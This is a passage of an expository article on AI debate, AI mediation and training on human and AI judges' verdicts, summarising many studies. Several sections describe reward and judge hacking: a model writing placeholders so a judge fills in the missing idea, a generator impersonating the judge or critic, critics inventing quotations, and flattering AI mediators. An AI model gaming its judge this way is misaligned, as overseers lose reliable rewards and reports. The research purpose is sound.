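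Carro and colleagues see this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, since a model that argues against its own leaning is in a sense lying. But the favoured side may have been easier to defend. All four models probably opposed taking the bribe, as did the judge, so a model assigned to argue for it had a weak case whatever its leaning. Having the models swap sides makes the contest fair between them, but the favoured side is still easier to defend. On average, the judge chose the same side of a question in 84.5 per cent of its 24 readings, whichever model argued for it. Another model, GPT-5, compared individual arguments and rated those that went against a model's leaning as clearer, more relevant and better supported, so the favoured side does not seem to have won by being better argued. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need questions on which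 the models lean in different directions.

If debaters do argue better for the side they favour, this could help judges on factual questions, where a capable model is usually right. On a question of value, the model's view is only its opinion, and arguing better for it would distort the record of what people want. Suppose 100 people would split evenly after good reflection, but one side's debater has a 50-point advantage. The verdicts would then split about 57 to 43. Asking more people would not remove the error, and if the model has a consistent outlook, the errors on many questions would point the same way. To counter this, a developer could first measure the models' leanings and give each side to a model that favours it, provided two models of similar skill disagree.

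A debater's skill also affects which side wins. OpenAI's o3 won 80 per cent of its simultaneous debates with Gemini 2.0 Flash, although each argued both sides equally often. Even if o3 won every debate when it had the easier side, it must have won at least 60 per cent when it had the harder one. So on many questions, the judge's answer depended on which model was arguing for it.

Carro and colleagues also ran debates in which the models spoke in turn and one of them chose its side. Before it chose, they described a judge who was likely to disagree with its leaning. For a model that put duty above retribution, for example, they described a vindictive judge inclined to vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side such a judge would like, but rarely switched when they had no description. A debater that knows its judge may therefore choose to defend what the judge already thinks,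 which is a good reason to assign the sides.

Speaking second was a clear advantage. Each pair of models held 290 of these debates and took turns to open, so the second speaker should have won about 145 if order made no difference. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain. The people who judged Liu and colleagues' detective stories seemed to favour whoever spoke first, so a fixed handicap for one position might make the bias worse. Carro and colleagues avoided the problem in their later experiment on facts, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by using only simultaneous speeches.

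### Tests that need no full answer

Even when nobody knows the right verdict, some things should make no difference to it. Irving and Askell's proposed résumé experiment relies on this, since most people agree that an applicant's name should not affect the decision. An experimenter could show some judges a résumé with one name and other judges the same résumé with the other, both with and without a debate. The results might look like this:

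| Invented example | White-sounding name | African American-sounding name | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 30% called back | 20% called back | 10 points |
| After debate | 26% called back | 23% called back | 3 points |

The debate would have reduced the effect of the name by seven points. If each of the four percentages came from 1,000 judgements, the 95 per cent interval for the reduction would be about 2 to 12 points. With 100 judgements each, it would be −10 to 24, and the experimenter could not tell whether the debate had helped. A debate could also pass the test without helping, because persuading judges to reject everybody would remove the effect of the name completely.

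Choices between gambles allow a similar test. Irving and Askell give the example of choosing between $2 for certain and a gamble that pays $1 with a 40 per cent chance and $3 otherwise. The gamble is worth $2.20 on average, but a cautious person may reasonably prefer the $2. In another version, the person receives $3 and must either give back $1 or accept a 40 per cent chance of giving back $2. The possible outcomes are the same, so someone who takes the certain option in one version and the gamble in the other is responding to the wording. If fewer people do this after a debate, their choices have become more consistent. Irving and Askell warn that simple gambles may not test debate well, because one debater can write out the whole calculation and leave the other with nothing to say. Debaters might also teach everyone to choose the higher average, which is consistent but ignores how people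 feel about risk.

Reversing the speaking order tests whether the order affects the verdict. Suppose Bali wins 65 per cent of verdicts when its debater speaks second and 45 per cent when its debater speaks first. The order has moved the result by 20 points, even though the average of 55 per cent looks like a slight preference for Bali. The experimenter needs different judges for the two orders, because someone who has already judged the debate will probably remember their decision. However, a judge can also pass this test by ignoring the debate. Carro and colleagues suspected that their judge chose so consistently partly because it already had opinions.

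A more demanding test is whether judges who start with different views move closer together for reasons they endorse. Moving closer is weak evidence by itself, because a misleading argument can have the same effect. An experimenter could ask each judge what changed their mind, then ask people who began on the other side whether that reason is relevant. Researchers who study citizens' assemblies use a related idea. Veri (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz wirkt vernünftig. Aber denkt sie wie wir?*, describes an assembly in which some members want drastic action on climate change, while others share many of their concerns but prefer gradual steps because they fear the economic effects. The two groups can come to understand how each other's concerns lead to different policies without agreeing on a policy. In nine of the 24 real deliberations that Veri discusses, the members' collective reasoning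 became significantly more coherent.

People may need help to reach a considered view. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) assigned 1,173 Americans to 391 small discussion groups. In some groups, a chatbot first helped each person think through their own view without pushing them towards an answer. These groups then had modestly better discussions than groups whose members had reflected alone or not at all, with better-justified arguments and more respect for objections. The benefit was largest where people disagreed. The study measured the quality of discussion, so it cannot show that anyone's final view was closer to their considered preference. Similarly, the other tests, and checks on whether verdicts last, can reveal a bad method but cannot prove that a good one found what people want.

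### Recording disagreement

Even if debate passes every test, people may still disagree about questions of value. Irving and Askell expect some disagreements between individuals and between cultures to persist even after ideal reflection. They cite Graham and colleagues, who argue that political views differ because people weigh the same basic moral considerations differently. If so, more facts will not bring everyone to the same answer.

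Suppose 100 hikers read the same debate about how an assistant should respond when someone plans a dangerous trip. Afterwards, 55 want it to argue against the trip and 45 want it to help without comment. A developer could record only the majority verdict. This gives the assistant a clear instruction, but it treats a 55–45 split as unanimous agreement and gives 45 people an assistant they do not want.

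The developer could instead record the spread, 55 to 45. This shows that the question is contested, and the assistant could ask each user which approach they prefer. It works less well for a decision that has to be the same for everyone, such as a public safety rule. A single percentage also doesn't show who disagrees with whom or why. Pol.is, an online platform, shows these divisions by having participants vote on each other's statements and grouping people who vote alike. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts this with methods that produce one consensus statement, and describes a way to choose several statements that represent different opinions in proportion to their support.

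A third possibility is to look for a statement that most people can accept, even if few would have chosen it first. For example, "Mention the main danger once, then help fully" might satisfy 80 of the 100 hikers. Neither debater would gain by proposing it, so someone else has to write it. Until recently, that had to be a human mediator.

### An AI mediator between people

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained an AI system to write such statements. They called it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. They used Chinchilla, a language model that is now several generations old, and ran part of the study in 2023, so the results say more about the method than about current systems. In all, 5,734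 people in the UK took part, usually in groups of five, and discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each round took about 15 minutes:

1. Each participant privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One model wrote several possible group statements, and another predicted how each participant would rank them.
3. The system used these predictions to hold a simulated election and chose a few statements to show the group.
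4. Participants ranked the statements and wrote criticisms of the winner.
5. The system used the criticisms to write revised statements, and participants voted again.

Participants preferred the AI system's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators were other participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the experiment does not show that the system would beat a professional. The criticisms helped, since participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two thirds of the time.

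The process also changed opinions. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage on the larger side minus the percentage on the smaller, so a group split four to one scores 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. In other groups, people read and rated each other's opinions but saw no group statement, and their agreement did not change. In a separate assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while opinions on Brexit did not change.

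A search for agreement could silence the minority. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and Tessler and colleagues used a measure of how close each text was to either side to estimate that they had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. But people's own opinions moved towards the majority more often than away from it. This may be because the majority had better reasons, or because agreeing with most of the group is comfortable. Tessler and colleagues point out that someone may also endorse a statement as a fair account of a "settled disagreement" without changing their mind. Endorsement is therefore weaker evidence of a shared preference than it seems.

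The system did not check facts either. If everyone in a group believes the same falsehood, the system can write a statement that they all accept but would reject if they knew more. A debate before the mediation could expose such errors.

### Objections and later tests

Participants' trust in the system may have affected the results, as Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggested in a letter to *Science*. According to MINT Research's summary, *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, people may have thought the system was objective because they misunderstood how its designers had tuned it and chosen its voting rule.

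*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) objects that the Habermas Machine's voting rule readily overrides a minority to please even a slight majority. Suppose three people in a group of five slightly prefer statement X to statement Y, while the other two find X unacceptable and can live with Y. A majority rule picks X, although Y is the common ground. The minority weights in the 2024 experiment are reassuring about an average group, but they do not guarantee that the minority will be protected in every group.

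Other critics question whether consensus is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus, so a system that maximises endorsement may work against the kind of discussion he had in mind.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, warn that with larger groups, a statement designed to please thousands of people may be short and bland, and that nobody could easily check whether the system had invented some of the opinions behind it. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then combining the statements ten at a time until one remains. Participants could inspect the statement at every level. They also suggest using AI critics or debates to check the mediator. The 2024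 experiment tested only small groups, and they say the larger scheme still needs testing. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that language models under-represent minority views in summaries and that the order in which they receive contributions affects the result.

AI mediation of personal disputes has had mixed results. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), 47.3 per cent of disputes with an AI mediator ended without agreement, compared with 54.2 per cent with no mediator and 58.0 per cent with a human one. With only 50 to 59 disputes in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance, though negative emotion fell significantly after the AI mediator's messages. But when AI systems prepared people for mediation in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), 36.6 per cent of their messages affirmed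 what the person had said, about twice the human mediators' rate. People who had talked to the AI system came to rate the disputed issues as slightly more important, while those who had talked to a human came to rate them as less important, so an AI mediator that flatters both sides may leave them further from agreement.

### Waiting instead of deciding

If neither debate nor mediation resolves a disagreement, the AI system can decline to settle it. Irving and Askell suggest that it could wait for further deliberation or look for an action that is reasonable whoever is right. They accept that waiting may not be the best choice but hope it is a safe one, because the result resembles a world without a powerful AI system. Waiting fails in their example of a driver whose brakes have stopped working, who may not know whether to swerve left or right around an obstacle but has to pick one quickly.

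Waiting can favour one side even when there is no emergency. Tessler and colleagues describe how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. Critics had objected that the old rules might be unfair to older people and ignored how urgently some patients needed a transplant. A public consultation led to a new system that doctors and patient groups praised, but it took 20 years. Kidneys still had to go to somebody meanwhile, so the delay helped the patients whom the old rules favoured.

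An assistant faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If it says nothing about the hiker's plan because people disagree about warnings, it does what the 45 hikers wanted. If it refuses to discuss the route until they agree, it is more cautious than many of the 55 would like. A developer could treat inaction as one of the competing answers and have a debater defend it, including the harm to people who have to wait. When the harms of acting and waiting look similar, the choice that people can more easily reverse is usually safer. Here that means giving the warning, because a hiker can easily switch off warnings but could die without one.

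## Training on debate verdicts

A developer who wants to train on people's verdicts can store them and fit a reward model to them, as developers do with ordinary comparisons of answers. Another option is to have an AI judge decide each debate during training and use its verdict directly as the reward. People can't easily fill that role because training needs verdicts faster than they can supply them. For *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen and colleagues added 7,512 comparisons in each of two rounds of training, even though their model was small.

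### Winners, probabilities and reasons

Suppose a hiker reads the debate about winter trips and decides that an assistant should warn people before helping them. The hiker is 60 per cent sure, and says the decisive point was that rescue helicopters cannot land on the ridge in high wind. A developer could store this verdict in several ways.

| Form | What the developer stores | What the record loses |
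|---|---|---|
| Winner | Warn | How sure the hiker was, and why |
| Probability | Warn, 0.6 | Why |
| Preference with its argument | Warn, 0.6, because helicopters cannot land there in high wind | Reasons the hiker left out, and arguments nobody made |

Most preference data record only which option won. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, point out that each such record carries at most one bit of information, so a reward model can fit the data using a feature that the winners share but that wasn't the reason they were chosen. In their example, a person teaching a robot to pick up boxes always prefers a large red box to a small blue one, because of its size. A reward model that has learned to favour red boxes fits these choices perfectly, but may choose the small box when the colours are swapped. A reward model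 trained on debate winners could similarly learn to prefer whatever is easiest to argue for.

Storing only the winner can also make people look more certain than they are. If 60 out of 100 judges choose the warning and the developer keeps every vote, the usual reward-model formula gives the warning a lead of about 0.4 points. If the developer stores only the majority result, widening the lead always reduces the model's penalty, just as it would if all 100 judges had agreed. A record of how the votes split, which *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) calls a soft label, avoids this. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) makes reproducing that split the goal of training, instead of treating it as noise around a single true score.

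A probability of 0.6 is still ambiguous, since it may mean that one hiker was undecided or that 60 hikers in 100 were certain. Another round of debate might help the undecided hiker, but it would probably not settle a split among hikers who are certain.

The probability may also be badly calibrated. The people who judged the COVID-19 debates were overconfident, and so was GPT-4-Turbo when Arnesen and colleagues asked it to state its confidence. They got better estimates by training it on human verdicts and using the probability it gave to each debater's name. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) suggests asking an AI judge the same question several times and averaging its verdicts. Arnesen and colleagues found the judge's confidence useful for training debaters. Two debaters, each trained on a different version of it, won 71 and 67 per cent of debates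 against one trained only on who had won. But *ResponseRank* (2025) warns that soft labels can be hard to use effectively.

Attaching the argument helps a reward model work out what the choice was about. Hwang and colleagues represent a robot's movement as a list of numbers, φ, and the person's stated reason as another list, ψ. They then separate out the part of φ that points in the same direction as the reason:

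$$\phi_{\parallel}=\frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^{2}}\,\psi$$

Training makes the preference depend mainly on the features the person gives as a reason. If the person says "because it picks up the large box", the model attributes the choice mostly to size rather than colour. When the misleading cues changed, the resulting reward models were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those trained by other methods.

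Results with language models are mixed. *R-Align* (2026) describes how a reward model may pick the better reply for its bullet points when the intended criterion was empathy. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), training a reward model on reasons as well as outcomes raised its average score from 76.8 to 82.9 per cent, but a model rewarded only for its reasoning sometimes gave a verdict that contradicted that reasoning. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, found that training language models on written reasons sometimes made them worse. It therefore seems sensible to keep the verdict and the argument together in training.

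People's stated reasons can also be wrong. In the experiment with secretly swapped texts, many people justified the text they had rejected. But even an imperfect reason helps a developer see where a preference might stop applying. A system that has learned to warn, but not why, will give the same warning on ridges where helicopters can land easily.

### Why an accurate judge may not stay accurate

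Whichever form a developer chooses, a judge that did well in tests may do badly once a system is trained to win its approval. Suppose an AI system answers half of a set of questions correctly and cannot learn to do better. The judge tells right answers from wrong ones perfectly, except that it accepts any answer containing a certain phrase. The system uses the phrase in one answer out of a hundred, so the judge is right 99.5 per cent of the time.

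Answers with the phrase always win, and the others win half the time. If each round of training scales how often the system gives an answer by how often that answer wins, the odds of its using the phrase double every round. After ten rounds, about 91 per cent of answers contain the phrase and the judge is right about 54 per cent of the time, although the judge has not changed. If the system could learn to answer every question correctly, the phrase would give it no advantage. Training therefore rewards such tricks most on the questions the system finds hardest.

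How often real AI judges agree with people also depends heavily on the answers they see. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on pairs of answers that people had already compared. The median judge agreed with people on 89 per cent of easy pairs, but average agreement fell to 45.6 per cent, worse than guessing, on pairs designed so that the worse answer looked better.

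Much of the information the judges needed was still present in their internal activity, so a verdict can leave out things that the judge's network represents. A small classifier that read this activity agreed with people 84.6 per cent of the time, or 68.6 per cent after Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and other surface features. But the classifier needs human labels to learn from, and a system trained to score well on it might also learn to exploit its errors.

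Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, found judge hacking when they trained a model to propose research ideas. An AI judge compared each proposal with the abstract of a published paper on the same problem. The model learned to write something like "... the answer part ..." in place of the idea. The judge, which had the abstract, filled in the missing idea while reasoning, concluded that the proposal matched, and gave it the full reward.

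Salimi and colleagues replaced this judge with a small panel, in which two AI analysts discuss the proposal and a third model decides. They tested both on 177 proposals that seven experts had labelled. With the single judge, 85 per cent of the proposals that received a reward deserved it, and with the panel, all of them did. However, the test only covered existing proposals, and further training could produce new tricks. The panel could also compare each proposal with a published abstract, and no such reference exists for what a hiker wants.

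### Adding a critic

An opponent that is also learning might expose new tricks as they appear. Arnesen and colleagues found early evidence of this by training debaters to argue about stories the judge could not read. Training the debaters made the AI judge about four percentage points more accurate, and the debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the stories. A consultant trained without an opponent quoted less and did not make the judge more accurate. But the researchers assigned the answers the debaters defended, so the experiment could not show whether debate teaches a system to give better answers of its own.

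Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. They used difficult competition-style mathematics problems, and each debate went as follows:

1. A generator wrote a solution ending in a final answer.
2. A critic read the solution and argued against it, usually in no more than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
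3. An AI judge read both and decided whether the final answer was right. It did this eight times independently.
4. The generator's reward was r, the share of the eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r. If six verdicts favoured the generator, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both the generator and the critic and learned from both roles. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. It could solve about 67 per cent of the problems by itself, and the model in training soon solved more. Kenton and colleagues had the true answers but kept them out of the training process and used them only to monitor it. The setup differs slightly from the basic debate game because the generator chooses its own answer and the critic does not have to defend another one.

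They compared this with the same training without a critic, and with training on the true answers, which shows roughly how well any judge could do.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | Levelled off |
| True answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

The critic raised peak accuracy by about two percentage points, or 45 per cent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on true answers. This modest gain is somewhat uncertain because it comes from three runs without a critic, four with one and only one on true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9 per cent probability that debate had the higher peak, but they say this figure is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

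Without a critic, accuracy fell after the peak while the reward kept rising. This decline matters more than the peak itself. A developer who has the true answers can stop training when accuracy is highest, but one training on questions of value cannot tell when that point has passed.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares its verdicts with the truth:

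$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here a is the number of right answers the judge accepts and b the number it rejects, while c and d are the numbers of wrong answers it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge who guesses scores about 0. Suppose 70 answers in 100 are right, and the judge accepts all of those and 15 of the 30 wrong ones. The judge's score is 0.64. If the generator becomes more persuasive and the judge accepts 27 of the wrong answers, the score falls to 0.27. The generator's wins rise from 85 to 97, although its answers are no better.

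Something similar happened without a critic, when the generator began to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. It did so in about 90 per cent of solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60 per cent. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge's score stayed stable for much longer, and the generator did not develop the same tricks, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Its accuracy levelled off about 40 per cent of the way through training and then held. This may be partly because the generator was learning more slowly, which would also slow its learning of tricks. To keep the two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the generator to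 write solutions. A much longer run would show whether the critic prevents hacking or only delays it.

The incentives were strong enough to override contrary instructions. When Kenton and colleagues told the generator to give wrong answers, it did so at first, but training brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak. They call this a mild test because a system that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

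They also tried showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred, much as developers usually ask people to compare two answers. The generator learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time, because the judge's preference depended on more than correctness. They had hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge harder to fool with a wrong one. The experiment was preliminary, but it suggests a risk in training on pairwise preferences.

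### Why the critic needs a word limit

In early runs without a word limit, the critic's arguments grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that the generator's accuracy then collapsed.

The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes and can adapt its attack, while the generator has to prepare for any attack. The critic's reward is 1 − r whether or not the solution is correct, so it gains by persuading the judge to reject correct solutions. The judge tended to favour longer arguments, and the critic learned to exploit this. Once the critic wins nearly every debate, the generator gets close to zero reward for correct and incorrect solutions alike, so it has almost no way to learn which are better.

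Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this takeover and gave similar peak accuracy. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used more bold text and occasionally dominated, but the generator's accuracy remained stable. However, 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error, just as 250 characters were too few to explain the iceberg trick.

Telling the critic to be honest was not a substitute for the limits. Most runs told it to act as an "honest broker" and to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and it ended up behaving just like a critic told to argue as strongly as possible. It pointed out steps that the generator had skipped, but it also complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as hard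 as possible whatever the truth. They accept that it may lie, since developers would discard it after training and keep only the generator's first answer. But they were unhappy with a critic that wrote in capitals about a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

The quality of the judge also mattered. When Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited the judge to fewer than fifty words, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them as real. Allowing the generator a rebuttal made the weakened judge nearly as accurate as the normal judge was without one, although the generator also used capital letters and accusations. A rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge.

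A more direct remedy is to check the critic's objections. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic picks the requirement that an output seems most likely to fail, and an external check decides whether the output fails it. The critic gains nothing by exaggerating, since it does not have to persuade anyone. This works for code that can be run and facts that can be looked up, but not for questions such as whether a warning is patronising, which no test can settle.

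### An experiment in which critics fooled the judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, who also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge. The generator's accuracy rose, but the judge got worse because the critic learned to condemn correct solutions in harsh and emotional language. In the longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it in the final turn, when the generator could no longer answer.

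The generator could improve while the judge got worse because the generator learns from differences between rewards. If correct solutions win 20 per cent of the time and wrong ones win 5 per cent, the judge is rejecting most of the correct solutions, but the generator still does better by being right. It stops learning only when the two rates are equal. A developer who looked only at the generator would have missed the problem, and any verdicts saved as a record of what judges think would have been mostly errors.

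Wells and colleagues used easier problems than Kenton and colleagues, and their model could solve most of them before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues held the model back by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or word fragments. Easier problems also leave a critic fewer real errors to find, so it has more to gain from inventing them. Kenton and colleagues also used a more capable model, set short word limits and retrained the whole model. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered most. Invented quotations appeared in Kenton and colleagues' own runs with a weakened judge, which suggests that the judge matters a good deal.

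### When a critic improves the labels

Before paying for training, a developer would like to know whether a critic will help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested this by measuring the accuracy of reward labels, without training a model on them. A strong model answered coding problems or visual logic puzzles, and a weaker judge decided whether each answer was right. In a debate, a critic first said whether it agreed with the answer, and then both sides argued their case. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, only the model that had answered could argue.

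They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change with debate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Coding | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Coding | +1.4 |
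| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Coding | −0.2 |

A simpler prompt reduced the larger Qwen pair's gain to 7.3 points, and neither of the last two changes was statistically significant.

Macro-F1 can rise just because a judge accepts fewer answers. If half the answers are wrong, a judge who guesses at random scores about 40 when it accepts 90 per cent of answers and 50 when it accepts half. But in the three successful pairs, judges became 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer and hardly more likely to reject a right one, so they did get better at telling the two apart. Accepting fewer wrong answers is the more valuable improvement for training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a system to repeat it.

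Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge, so it could add little. Those judges also checked less once a critic had spoken. Without a critic, the gpt-oss judge verified the answer itself in 67 to 82 per cent of the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 16 to 31 per cent, and tended to summarise what the critic had said instead.

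There are only five pairs, and both conditions fail together in the same two, so nobody can tell which condition matters more. *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, updated in June 2026 with results from mathematics) describes the requirement as a threshold of ability that the judge must pass, similar to the one Irving and Askell proposed for human judges. The judge has to be good enough to check an argument but worse than the critic at finding errors, and that range may be narrow.

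Rebuttals rarely changed the labels. Judges who read only the opening statements agreed with those who read the full debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases, so a single critique may be enough when a developer wants labels and is not trying to train a debater.

It is less clear whether the critic needs training. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment studied this without retraining any model. As a stand-in for training, they generated many solutions and critiques and selected those that did best with the judge. On coding problems, selecting the solutions the judge liked most lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. Also selecting the most effective critiques made no clear difference. But Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a critic that did not learn was no better than having no critic. These findings could both be right, because selecting among 50 ready-made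 solutions puts less pressure on a judge than thousands of training steps, and it cannot produce a trick that carries over from one problem to the next. Arcadia Alignment's main experiments also covered only 28 questions, too few to rule out a small benefit from selecting critiques.

A large part of the problem seems to be that models learn tricks that work on the judge across many questions. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data, skill at convincing the judge still transferred fairly well to unseen problems, while skill at mathematics transferred much less well. They suggest that an AI judge makes the same mistakes on many questions, whereas each mathematical skill helps with only a few.

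### What mathematics cannot show about preferences

None of these training experiments used people's considered preferences as the target. Kenton and colleagues expect subjective questions to be harder, because a judge can check a mathematical step but has no equally reliable way to check a persuasive argument.

An honest critic can find no fault in a correct proof, but nearly every answer to a question of value has a real drawback, so a critic who earns 1 − r could attack almost any answer without lying. Training might then favour the answer that is hardest to criticise over the one that people want most. For example, an assistant might learn to tell every hiker to consult a qualified guide. That advice is hard to attack but of little use to someone who has hiked alone for twenty years.

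Elasky and colleagues' condition is also hard to apply to preferences. A developer needs to know which answers are right to find out whether a critic classifies them better than the judge. The critic may well know more than the hiker about helicopters, but the hiker usually knows more about how much a warning would annoy them. A single verdict combines both judgments, so a critic could improve the factual part and distort the part about the hiker's preferences.

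A developer with no true answers to check against would also be unable to see that accuracy was falling as the reward rose. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest substituting the verdicts of a more powerful AI judge that isn't used in training. That might reveal tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but not biases that both judges share.

It is also unknown whether human judges would stay reliable during training. Kenton and colleagues' judge never changed, so it could not learn to recognise repeated tricks. People might learn to, or they might get tired and stop checking. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect people to design the rules, audit the results and revise the protocol rather than judge most training debates, since a single attempt at a task may run to millions of tokens. Human preferences would then affect training mainly through an AI judge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that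 even direct human comparisons are not ground truth in the way that mathematical labels are, because reasonable people may disagree.

Finally, the trained system answers without a debate. This does no harm in mathematics, where a correct answer is correct with or without a debate. But a hiker who wanted the warning after hearing about the helicopters may not speak for hikers who have never heard the argument, or for those who have heard it and disagree. A developer could train the system to give the decisive reason along with its answer, so that users can reject it. To check the AI judge, the developer could also regularly give people a sample of new debates and plenty of time to decide. If their verdicts and the AI judge's increasingly disagree as training continues, the system may be learning what the AI judge favors instead of what people prefer.

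## Whether the gains last: repeated testing

A developer who trains a system on debate verdicts assumes that the verdicts will still hold when people use it, perhaps months later. The experiments with human judges provide little evidence for this, because the experimenters measured accuracy within minutes of the debate. A judge who learned that Concorde carried passengers may forget it within a week, and a hiker who asked for warnings while thinking about rescue helicopters may find them annoying months later.

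### Four meanings of a lasting gain

To find out whether a gain from debate lasts, an experimenter has to ask the same participants again. Repeating the experiment a month later with new participants and getting the same result shows that debate can produce the gain again, but the first group may have lost theirs. At least four claims like these are easy to confuse, and each needs a different test.

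| Claim | What the test keeps the same | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| The person still holds the improved view | Person and question | Time |
| The gain carries over | Person | Question |
| The gain recurs | Type of question and rules | Debaters and judges |
| The gain survives stronger debaters | Type of question, rules and kind of judge | Debaters' skill |

The best-supported claim is that the gains recur when debate is tested again. In four experiments with different questions and debaters, judges did nine or ten points better with debate than with a single adviser who was wrong half the time. A proper test needs new debates as well as new judges, because a hundred people who read the same transcript test only one debate. The experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used 200 debates, but copies of a single model wrote them all. The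 same experiment also tested whether the gains carried over to related questions, and found a rise that was well within chance.

Nobody can fully test the claim about stronger debaters. Liars may lose only because they lack practice, so *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests letting debaters practise against each other and keeping the ones who win most. Even then, there might be a better strategy that none of them has found, so a developer would have to repeat the test with each new generation of models. A critic kept an AI judge fairly reliable through one training run in mathematics, but human judges have not faced debaters trained against them in this way.

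A gain can show up on one of these tests but not another. For example, every new group of judges might improve by ten points, then forget everything within a month. On a question of fact, the forgetting would hardly matter, because the developer already has the correct verdict and it stays correct. It matters much more when the verdict is supposed to describe the judge. If the hiker goes back to not wanting warnings, the developer's record describes only what the hiker briefly wanted.

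No published debate experiment appears to have retested its human judges after a delay. Carro and colleagues collected final answers straight after the debate or a short discussion of it. Liu and colleagues planned about 15 minutes per person for the whole detective study. Both teams recruited through Prolific, an online platform that lets researchers invite the same people back, so a retest would have been practical. For now, evidence on whether the gains last has to come from studies of things other than debate.

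### AI advice, two days later

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate a chatbot's advice right after receiving it and again when they had probably used it. Eight people used a browser extension for two weeks. After a conversation about a trip, for example, the extension prompted the person for ratings on a five-point scale. It then searched for an email on the same topic that shared enough words with the conversation, such as a hotel booking confirmation. When it found one, it showed the person the old conversation and prompted them for new ratings.

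The extension recorded 182 conversations. People rated 71 of them twice, with an average gap of 44 hours.

| Quality rated | Rating went up | Rating went down |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 |
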